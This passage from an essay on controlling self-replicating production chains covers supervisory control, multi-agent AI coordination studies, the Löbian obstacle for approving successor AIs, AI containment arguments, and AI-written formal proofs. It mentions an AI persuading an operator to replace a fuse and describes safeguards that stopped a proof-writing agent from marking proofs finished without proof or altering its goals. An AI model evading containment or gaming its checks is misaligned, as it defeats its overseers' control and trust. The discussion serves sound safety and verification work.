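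The basic theory lets a supervisor permit or forbid events but not make them happen, which an emergency stop requires. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, study supervisors that can force an event, pre-empting anything else the plant might have done. They prove that a supervisor with a partial view can enforce a specification this way only under a stricter condition, which is that one choice of forced events must be right in all the situations it cannot tell apart. For instance, forcing a halt may be right for a robot moving towards a worker but wrong for one holding molten metal over a walkway. If both robots send the same signals, the supervisor cannot act correctly in both cases.

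Even when a supervisor exists, finding it may take too much computation. Three machines with three states each have 27 combinations of states. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) gives the example of ten machines with five states each, which have about 10 million combinations. For a thousand three-state machines, the number of combinations is 478 digits long.

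Engineers can reduce the work by giving each rule its own small supervisor. When Ramadge and Wonham added repair rules to the buffer example, a single supervisor needed 96 states, while a few much simpler ones running together controlled the plant in exactly the same way. But small supervisors can block one another, and ruling this out may again require exponential computation. Engineers can also use a high-level manager that works from a simplified model of the plant. Wonham and colleagues explain that the plant may then do less than the model predicts, because the model omits details that affect how the manager's commands work. Adding those details fixes this but can make the manager's model larger than the original.

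In 2018, Wonham and colleagues found few realistic industrial applications, although one team had designed a supervisor for an MRI scanner's patient support system, which had over 6 billion states.

These results assume that the model includes every event that matters, that the supervisor never fails, and that its decisions take effect before the next event. A breakdown is easy to model, but a screw with the wrong thread is included only if an engineer thought of it. Someone also has to write the specification, a practical problem that Ramadge and Wonham leave aside. Each machine added to the chain changes the model, so a supervisor that is correct for 1,000 machines may not be correct for 1,001 unless the designer proves it correct for any number.

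### When several controllers each see part of the chain

Suppose two controllers each see only some of the events. Each sends a vote to a central station, which combines the votes and permits or forbids the next step. The designer wants to know whether the controllers can be programmed to enforce the specification. This problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every plant.

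Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, proved this for designs with no restriction on how the station combines the votes, by showing that the control problem is equivalent to an observation problem that Stavros Tripakis had proved undecidable in 2004. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, proved the stronger result that the problem remains undecidable when each vote is a single bit and the station uses one fixed rule, exclusive-or (XOR), which permits the step only if the votes differ.

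Yin's proof relies on a puzzle about rewriting words. Suppose that *ab* and *ba* are interchangeable, and so are *c* and *bb*. Then *abc* can become *bac* and after that *babb*. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that no algorithm can tell, for every set of rules and every pair of words, whether one word can become the other. Yin builds a plant from any such puzzle, with the following requirements:

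1. In some runs both controllers see the same word, and they must vote the same way.
2. In other runs the words they see differ by one use of a rule, and again they must vote the same way. All words that the rules connect must therefore get the same vote.
3. In one special run the controllers see the two words from the puzzle, and they must vote differently.

Suitable programs exist exactly when the rules do not connect the two words. An algorithm that settled every control problem of this kind would therefore solve every word puzzle, and no algorithm can do that. The problem is hard because neither controller knows what the other has seen. A vote in one run restricts the votes in runs that look similar to one of the controllers, and these restrictions can form a chain of any length.

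The result rules out a general method for deciding whether two controllers can run a factory, though they may still be able to run a particular one. The problem becomes decidable if the station permits a step only when both controllers allow it, or whenever at least one does, although the computation still grows exponentially with the number of controllers. Requiring both to agree is also the safer rule for orders to build more machines. The problem is also decidable in principle if each controller has a fixed amount of memory, since a computer could try every possible program, but the search would usually take too long.

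By contrast, an algorithm can check in polynomial time, relative to the number of states, whether one controller with a partial view can enforce a specification. This favours a single controller, as long as it can handle all the reports.

### One coordinator or many agents

Two studies from 2026 measured how well AI agents coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four simulated settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose agents could message one another achieved 30%, and a team that could not communicate achieved 7%.

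Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead with no jobs of its own and told it to create the most value by the end, which improved results at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator.

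A team can also do well if its members have good procedures. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases and the coordinator in 84.3%. After the researchers gave the teams three clear instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, their success rate rose to 95.3%. Lack of information was not the main problem for Opus 5. When patients' details came in over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases the teams missed.

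The users in that study had different goals. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents with a shared goal, which is closer to a factory under one owner. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight others. The team had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both.

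With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A designer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

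Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, although the link was weaker for news articles. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. The lead alone often helped, while the specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently. Having agents review each other's work or use a group chat was unreliable.

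For a production chain, both studies support making one controller responsible for the behaviour of the whole and giving it the authority to act. The percentages are unlikely to apply to factories. The largest team had 52 agents, far fewer than the machines in a big chain, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. A robot cannot inspect a neighbour's worn gear as easily as their agents could open any file in a shared workspace. A software team can rerun a failed program with little loss, but a faulty robot may waste material or injure someone. A manufacturer could repeat the comparison in a simulation of its own plant and then on a small line before relying on the result.

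### Enough speed

A good order can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose an assembly station keeps a stock of 100 motors, and normal deliveries match what it uses. A spoiled batch cuts the stock to 80. Every hour the controller checks the stock and adjusts the next delivery by the full difference between the stock and 100. The table shows the stock when the adjustment takes effect at once, and when it arrives one or two hours late.

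| Hour | No delay | One hour late | Two hours late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 140 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 240 |

Without a delay, the controller corrects the shortage within an hour. With a one-hour delay, it keeps ordering extra motors after the stock has recovered, and the stock swings between 80 and 120 indefinitely. With a two-hour delay, each swing is larger than the last, and the station runs out of motors by hour 18. The controller uses the same rule and accurate readings in all three cases.

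Smaller corrections can make the loop stable again. If changes arrive d hours late, the controller must correct less than this share of the difference each hour:

2 × sin(90° / (2d + 1))

The limit on each correction is 62% for a two-hour delay and 15% for a ten-hour delay. With a two-hour delay and corrections of one third, the stock returns to 100 motors after five hours, overshoots by about seven and then settles. A distant controller can therefore be stable if it makes small corrections, but it will be slow to fix real problems.

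Adding layers can only partly solve the capacity problem, because each layer delays orders, and an overloaded controller delays them much more. Controllers close to the machines should handle fast corrections, such as those to temperature or stock, while the top controller can set targets that change slowly. The chain may still outgrow its planned size if a stop order takes too long to arrive.

Messages can also go unread even when they arrive on time. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents placed a shared order, such as a group meal, for several users. Other agents had nearly always sent one user's special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47–67% of the time when it ordered. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of these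 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. A factory could use the same check before any step that is hard to undo, such as switching on a new machine.

### Surviving the controller's own failure

When a controller stops, cases pile up. Suppose 600 cases arrive each hour and a team of 33 people can handle 660. If their system goes down for an hour, they return to 600 waiting cases and need ten hours to catch up, because they can clear only 60 extra cases an hour. A team of 30 would never catch up, because it can handle only the 600 new cases each hour. Engineers can test this by switching the controller off during a trial and recording what the machines do, including whether they keep building, and how long the backlog lasts.

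The rest of the chain also has to detect the failure. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, the test software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, but calls to the retired agents continued. In teams running the model GPT-5.6-terra without a message channel, 75 calls went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment before their deadline. When a supervisor stops answering, the system should raise an alarm and automatically send its cases to another controller.

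A controller running on bad data is harder to detect than one that has stopped, because its orders still arrive on time and in the right form. Engineers can feed it false readings during a trial to see whether anything else in the chain detects the error. The check has to use separate sensors, since a monitor that reads the same faulty thermometer as the controller will get the same wrong temperature.

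Backups need the same independence. If two controllers are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of that downtime comes from a fault they share, such as a bug in the same software, both are down at once about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as much. A backup also needs enough capacity for the chain's current size. If engineers sized it for a chain of 1,000 machines and nobody has enlarged it, it will have to control 4,000 after the chain doubles twice.

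## What the incompleteness theorems rule out and what they leave possible

A designer can deal with limits on capacity or speed by adding controllers or building faster ones. But one objection, from mathematical logic, would apply however good the controllers were. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine can prove statements. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that some formal systems cannot settle every question that can be stated in them.

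The objection is that a chain of machines that builds all of itself will always need someone outside it to certify it. Such a chain must contain its own description, including the rules by which its controllers reason. Those rules form a formal system, and no such system can prove every truth about itself. On this argument, the chain therefore cannot certify its own reasoning or the machines it builds, which reason by the same rules. Adding more rules only produces a bigger system with a gap of its own.

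This argument combines a claim about self-description with a claim about self-verification. Self-description is possible, and the limits on self-verification are too narrow to support the argument.

### How a machine can contain its own description

The usual argument against self-description is that it leads to an infinite regress, because each description would need a further description of itself. Sceptics have used this argument against self-reproducing machines. *Theoretical Background*, from NASA's 1980 study, also covers a machine with no stored description. Such a machine would have to examine itself, but the part that does the examining could not examine itself.

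The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave a more formal version in *On a Logical Paradox Implicit in the Notion of a Self-Reproducing Automaton* (1959). He treated a machine as a function f that turns inputs from a set A into products from a set B. To define f, we first have to specify what A and B contain. But if the machine can reproduce, B contains f itself, so we cannot specify either one before the other.

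Von Neumann's double use of the tape avoids the regress. Programmers use the same trick to write a quine, a program that prints its own text. An English version is:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line again. The words appear once as an order and once as material to copy.

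The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick is very general. Every program is a finite text, so we can number all possible programs. Write run(e) for what program number e does when it runs. Let f be any procedure that takes the number of one program, always finishes, and returns the number of another. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some program e for which:

run(e) = run(f(e))

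In other words, however f rewrites programs, at least one program behaves exactly like its rewritten version. If f turns program e into a program that prints e, the theorem gives a quine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that if f turns e into a program that builds a machine from description e, the theorem gives a self-reproducing machine.

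Kleene's theorem also shows what is wrong with Rosen's paradox. The set B can consist of program texts or arrangements of parts, and either set exists before anyone picks out a particular machine. The machine's text belongs to B, but the text is not the function the machine carries out. A quine stops once it has printed its text, whereas the product of a constructor starts constructing in turn, as Sayama points out. This difference matters for controlling factories because solving the problem of self-description does nothing to limit their growth.

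A machine can even start without a complete description of itself. James Thatcher showed this in 1970, using results that he and C. Y. Lee had obtained in 1963. In his design, some of the machine's circuits emit a description of the rest of the machine. These circuits are simple enough for the machine to infer their structure from what they emit, which completes the description.

Richard Laing went further in 1976 and did without the stored description. His machine builds a separate analyser, which moves over the original, identifies each part and its position, and reports back. A part of a machine can therefore examine the whole piece by piece, even though it may not be able to take it in all at once.

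The NASA team still preferred a stored program for real factories because it is simpler and because a machine that builds from an inspection of itself would pass on its own wear and damage. But the team saw another use for self-inspection. A machine can compare its stored description with what it finds by inspection, and any difference is a sign that something has changed since it was built. This is a useful check on the machine's structure, but a machine can match its description and still be badly designed.

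Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own behaviour for a limited number of steps. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish and the theorem would not apply. They call this ability introspection and conjecture that AI systems need it to keep improving themselves without human help, though they judge that current language models have only a partial form of it. Even if the conjecture is correct, a chain that reproduces from a fixed design does not need introspection, because it does not have to improve anything.

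### The theorems of Gödel, Löb and Rice

The limits on self-verification come from three theorems. Let T be a formal system, and write T ⊢ P if T proves the statement P. Gödel numbered statements and proofs so that facts about proofs become facts about whole numbers. T can therefore contain a statement □P that means "T proves P". The statement that T is consistent, Con(T), is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

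| Theorem | In symbols | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's second (1931) | If T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T) | A computer can list the axioms of T, and T has enough arithmetic to represent its own proofs |
| Löb's (1955) | If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P | The same, except that T need not be consistent |
| Rice's (1953) | No program can decide, for every e, whether run(e) has property C | C depends only on what a program computes, some programs have it and others do not, and there is no limit on their time or memory |

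Gödel's better-known first theorem is that, under similar conditions, there is a statement of arithmetic that T can neither prove nor disprove. His second theorem concerns one particular statement, that T is free of contradictions. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, states both for systems that include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, though considerably weaker systems also qualify. The theorems don't apply to every system. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a method that settles every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. A controller that only has to compare sums against limits could stay within this more limited arithmetic.

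The second theorem is less of a problem for engineers than it sounds, because a proof of Con(T) in T would be no reason to trust T. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

Löb's theorem is more of a problem because it concerns trust in proofs. It shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that T already proves, whereas we would like T to prove this for every P. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing Con(T).

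The proof is short. It needs three properties of □, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions. If T proves A, it also proves □A. T proves that □A and □(A → B) together imply □B. And T proves that □A implies □□A. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a statement L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves L, then P".
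2. In T, □L implies □(□L → P), and it also implies □□L. Together these give □P, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Suppose that T also proves □P → P. Then it proves □L → P.
4. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* applies the same reasoning to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents. Those logics meet the three conditions and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs do not contradict each other. They become inconsistent once they allow self-referential statements. Modeling controllers that reason about their own reasoning therefore requires a different logic, and the paper offers two.

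Rice's theorem concerns the behaviour of programs rather than proofs. It implies that no program can determine correctly, for every program, whether that program ever sends the stop signal. A computer can still check whether a program's text contains the word *stop* by searching it. Sayama describes a similar result by Fred Cohen, who proved that no detector can tell, for every program, whether it copies itself. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own text and copies itself only if the answer is "no". The detector would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave.

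Unlike Gödel's second theorem, Rice's theorem is not specifically about self-examination. An outside inspector with a fixed method faces the same limit.

### What a parent can prove about its successor

Suppose that a parent controller and its successor both reason in T, and each takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Write S(b) for "action b is safe". Before the parent switches the successor on, it tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe:

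1. The successor takes action b only if T proves S(b). The parent therefore needs to prove □S(b) → S(b) for every b.
2. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular b only if T proves S(b) itself.
3. The parent would thus have to prove in advance that every possible action is safe, including tipping molten metal onto a walkway.
4. If T also proves that this action is unsafe, T is inconsistent.

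A parent system builds a successor so that it does not have to work through every action itself. But if both reason in the same consistent formal system, the parent cannot prove in that system that everything the successor proves is true, so it cannot approve the successor's actions without checking the proofs behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

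The simplest way around this limit is to have each successor reason in a weaker system than its parent. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₂₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁₉, which can approve one that uses T₁₈. The twentieth successor uses T₀ and can approve only something weaker than ordinary arithmetic. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would make the line longer, but the designer would have to accept more assumptions without proof, and the line would still end.

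Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could indefinitely approve successors much like themselves. They found technical methods that avoid the loss of strength, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. In particular, they did not find a satisfactory rule for agents that reason with probabilities.

The loss of strength comes from approval, not construction. In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), the mathematician John Myhill showed that a machine can start an endless line of descendants, each able to prove everything its parent can and more. One can picture each parent giving its child an extra axiom stating that the parent's own system, T, is consistent. The child can then prove this statement, Con(T), which the parent could not.

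But the parent cannot prove the axiom it hands over, and if its system is inconsistent, the child's will be too. A child can prove its parent's system consistent, but not the reverse. Gödel's incompleteness result also applies to the line as a whole, because a computer could list all the axioms that the descendants will ever use, and together they form one system with truths it cannot prove.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, distinguishes between a parent accepting its successor's judgement about one particular action and affirming in advance every judgement the successor could ever make. Only the blanket approval runs into the full Löbian difficulty. If the successor sends its parent a proof that an action is safe, the parent can check the proof line by line and then has a proof of its own. Weaver therefore suggests letting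 the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, he suggests restricting which parts of its code it may change.

In a factory, the successor could plan the work while an unchanged controller checks each risky step before carrying it out. This loses some of the benefit of delegation, because the controller has to keep up with the planner. But checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, and most steps in a factory are not risky enough to need a proof.

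Later researchers have tried to replace proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They count one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The agents they study choose the response that had the best expected result before they learned what situation they were in.

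In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it reaches its decisions. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then a plan without it that leads to the same outward behaviour. The two plans score equally, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

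Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision at the start, so there is no later decision-maker for it to trust. A more realistic agent chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too. Their theorem for this kind of agent assumes that such problems do not arise. They describe all their results as sketches.

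This kind of trust also does not guarantee safety. An agent with a badly chosen goal may not want to change it, and would pass it on as reliably as it would a good one.

Probabilistic guarantees weaken over a long chain of designs. If each new design has an independent 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is 98% for 20 designs in a row and 37% for 1,000. Grigoryan lists several proposed ways around the obstacle, including probabilistic reasoning, limits on proof length and judging successors by their behaviour, and concludes that none fully removes it.

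### From the theorems to a factory

Most new machines in a production chain are copies, and copies hardly raise the successor problem. If engineers have good reason to trust one controller, they have the same reason to trust the same program in a million others, provided the copying and the hardware are sound. They need a new argument only when someone changes the design, so a chain could go through 20 generations of one design with a single argument about its program.

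Engineers need to verify only the controller they build, not every possible program. Undecidability applies to infinite families of questions. A single yes-or-no question about one fixed controller is always decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. The engineers still have to find out which, but they need only one proof, and they can choose a design that makes that proof easy.

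Suppose a controller closes a furnace relay only when two sensors both read below 850 °C. An engineer can prove this from a few lines of code, however complicated the scheduling program that sends requests to the relay. The proof doesn't cover whether the sensors are accurate, so the engineer would have to test those separately.

Rice's theorem, strictly read, also does not apply to finite machines. A controller with limited memory has a limited number of states, so a computer could in principle check them all. But the number of states can have hundreds of digits, as in the earlier example of a thousand three-state machines. The difficulty is then the amount of computation, which engineers can reduce by using simpler controllers or by proving things about whole groups of states at once.

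A designer can also use another system to prove that T is consistent. Adding the axiom Con(T) to T does this only by assuming the result. Gerhard Gentzen gave a more informative proof for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. That principle can be questioned too, and however many stronger systems people use, they still have to accept some axioms without proof. In practice, a wrong assumption about a sensor or a motor is far more likely to cause trouble than a contradiction in arithmetic.

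In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) relate the theorems most closely to a decision that a factory would have to make. They consider a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for a program. They want the gate to be sound, accepting only real improvements, and complete, accepting all of them. Using Kleene's theorem, they construct a replacement that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so no gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

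Moser and colleagues also rule out some obvious ways around this limit. A gate that flips coins fails too, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time, because a computer could work through every possible sequence of flips and turn it into an ordinary gate. The limit therefore blocks probabilistic reasoning, though Löb's theorem may not. Nor can a gate be guaranteed to find even one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one.

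A factory can give up completeness, however. A check that accepts only replacements with a valid proof of safety is sound if the proof rules are sound, but it will reject some good designs. This is usually the right choice for a chain of machines, because rejecting an improvement reduces output somewhat, while a bad controller may spread to every machine.

The guarantees also return if the gate has a fixed number of candidates and a time limit for each test, because it can then run every test. With 200 candidates, 10,000 tests each and one second per test, one computer needs about 23 days and a hundred computers need under six hours. But Moser and colleagues can then guarantee only the score on those tests, and they construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

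Something like this could easily happen in a plant that tests each robot for four hours:

| Software version | Output per hour in the test | Working life | Lifetime output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 parts | 5,000 hours | 500,000 parts |
| 2 | 105 parts | 4,000 hours | 420,000 parts |
| 3 | 110 parts | 3,000 hours | 330,000 parts |

In this invented example, each version beats the one before it in the test because it moves faster, and the test ends before the faster movements wear out the joints. Comparing each new version's test results with its predecessor's would never reveal the decline in durability. To detect it, the plant would have to run some robots for thousands of hours or measure wear directly.

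### Claims that control or self-verification is impossible

Some recent writers draw much stronger conclusions. Reflexive Reality's *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, an article by the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack, presents a computer-checked theorem about systems that can represent their own computations. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such a system cannot have an internal procedure that always finishes and correctly certifies that property in every case. A related theorem rules out a procedure that correctly judges every possible self-modification.

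Spivack then concludes that no version in a line of self-improving AIs can guarantee that the next one is safe, but this does not follow from the theorem. A system without a method for judging every modification may still be able to prove that a particular one is harmless, for instance because it changes the scheduling program and leaves the furnace relay alone. Spivack himself accepts that formally specifying limited properties can be productive.

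He also says that his theorem does not constrain external verification, which is true, but Rice's theorem rules out a fully general method for outside inspectors as well. An outside inspector is still useful because it is more likely to have different blind spots from the inspectors within the chain. This matters because Spivack proves that several checks cover more than one check does only if they cover different things. If two inspectors both measure only dimensions, for example, neither will find a bad weld. A chain could also include several different inspection methods of its own.

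Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of a superintelligent AI is impossible. By complete control she means predicting all of its actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. One of her arguments, taken from Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. If a harmful action is added to the end of any program, the new program does harm only if the original one finishes. A method that could always predict harm would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

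This rules out perfect prediction for all programs, but preventing harm does not always require predicting what a program will do. A fuse that melts at 10 amps limits the current whatever program is running, and a robot bolted to the floor cannot leave the building. Haider's argument is more worrying for a system that could do harm in ways nobody has thought of, such as persuading an operator to replace the fuse. Preventing that requires finding all the routes to harm, and the halting problem does not show that this is impossible for a particular factory.

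Haider also uses the order "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey, as evidence that explicit control is flawed. A controller could reject an order like this as meaningless and still obey every order to stop.

Haider also describes Löb's theorem too broadly. She writes that a weaker system runs into contradictions if it tries to prove that a stronger one is reliable. But an engineer can prove that an adding circuit is correct even though it adds millions of times faster than the engineer. Löb's theorem is much narrower and blocks a system's blanket proof that all of its own proofs are true. Haider's practical advice is still moderate. She recommends that people give up on perfect containment and manage the risk with formal verification, monitoring and human oversight.

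### Whether the limits favour people

If the theorems limited machines but not people, they would be a reason to have people do the certifying. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the theorems do limit machines but not people, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a formal system F captured all of your mathematical reasoning. Gödel's method gives a statement G that in effect means "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. You can see that G is true, but F cannot prove it, so F did not capture all of your reasoning. The same argument works for any F, and Lucas and Penrose concluded that human minds are not machines.

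The weak point is the condition that F is consistent. You can see that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, you would have to know that F is consistent. You may have good grounds for believing this of a simple system, but a system that captured all of your reasoning would be enormously complicated, and you could not easily rule out a contradiction in it. People do contradict themselves, and mathematicians sometimes publish proofs that turn out to be wrong. Grigoryan adds that a machine, like a person, can recognize the truth of G for systems weaker than its own.

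The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction. This does not make other people better at logic than Lucas, because anyone can write a similar sentence about each of them.

A newer result looks at first like support for human inspectors. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the properties strictly:

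- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In its simplest form, the proof uses a program that runs the AI on the program's own text. If the AI answers that the program always finishes, the program loops forever; otherwise, it stops at once. An accurate AI cannot answer that the program always finishes, because giving that answer would make it false. The program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that the AI is accurate can prove this in two lines, but the AI itself can never give the correct answer.

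Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that the AI always finishes and never enters one. Time limits do not remove the gap completely. For any limit, there is a program whose behaviour within that time has a very short proof, but an accurate AI needs nearly all of that time to answer. Training a new version of the AI to handle the troublesome program does not help for long, because someone can write another program aimed at the new version.

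Humans have an advantage in this proof only because they are outside the system. Another AI that assumed the first was accurate could write the same two lines. A person could also be in the first AI's position. For example, a program could wait for the chief engineer's verdict, loop forever if she declares that it always finishes, and stop otherwise. She cannot truthfully declare that it always finishes, but her deputy can see that it will stop as long as she is accurate.

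The proof also works only if the trust is justified. If the AI is inaccurate, the people who trust it may "prove" that a program finishes when it does not. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans reason better in general, and they stress that their result concerns worst cases. An AI that could never solve a single self-referential puzzle would fail their definition of human-level, even if it was better than any engineer at finding real faults.

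For a production chain, the theorems therefore support using an inspector that is separate from the system it inspects, but they do not settle whether that inspector should be a person. A person who follows a written checklist is running an algorithm, so Rice's theorem applies to the checklist as much as to a program. Someone who relies on judgement instead is not bound to one method, but has no guarantee of being right. The case for giving people the final decision has to rest on other grounds, such as who is responsible for the result.

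## Verifying machines that other machines have built

An inspector that is separate from the chain still needs a method. Verification means showing, by proof or by test, that a machine or program has a stated property. Machines that other machines have built need both kinds. A proof can cover every situation the program might meet, but it does not cover the metal. A test covers the real machine, but only in the situations that somebody tried. A sensible order of work is:

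1. Write down the property to guarantee, precisely enough that two engineers would agree on whether a given machine has it.
2. Make the property depend on as little as possible. For the furnace relay, that means a few lines of code and not the scheduling program.
3. Prove what can be proved about that small part, and list everything the proof assumes.
4. Test the finished machine, above all where the proof relies on an assumption about hardware.
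5. Have something that the chain did not build check the proof and repeat the measurements.

The property comes first because engineers who write it after the tests can easily choose one that the machine has already passed.

### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checking program confirms each step in order. Finding a proof is harder because the steps have to be chosen, and most choices don't lead to a proof. With ten plausible moves at each point, a 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, but checking it takes only 20 steps. A good search program avoids most of the unsuccessful sequences but still has to do far more work than the checker.

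This difference makes it possible to use proofs from an author nobody trusts. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, took 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory, and deleted the experts' proofs but kept the statements. A general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new proofs, and the proof checker Coq accepted or rejected each one. After a rejection, the agent received the line that failed and the goal it had not yet proved, then tried again. It proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours.

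Wrong proofs only waste time, but Kan and colleagues still had to stop the agent from changing what it had to prove. Their software blocked a command that marks a proof as finished without proving anything, and new axioms that assume the goal. It also checked that the agent had not dropped or altered a lemma. A factory that uses AI to write proofs about its controllers needs the same protection.

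The checker has to be trustworthy, which is easier to ensure if it is small. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, recommends a few thousand lines of code, short enough for people to audit completely, with independent versions in other languages as a cross-check. De Moura created Lean, the proof checker that most recent AI work uses. He also argues that the company that supplies the AI should not supply the checker, because it would have a conflict of interest.

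Small checkers can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, and Lean's checker accepted it. According to the developers' explanation, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof exploited a missing check in Lean. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. A third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of Lean's design.

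In August the developers fixed another bug, which had let through a false proof that nanoda also accepted. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), they believe Lean4Lean does not have this bug. Each checker has missed something, so running current versions of all three is safer than relying on any one of them. It is also practical, since *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that its checker can verify the whole of Lean's main mathematics library and runs only 20–50% slower than the official one.

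### What the seL4 proofs cover and what they assume

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what memory and devices each program may use. In a factory controller, seL4 could stop a faulty scheduling program from overwriting the furnace's safety program.

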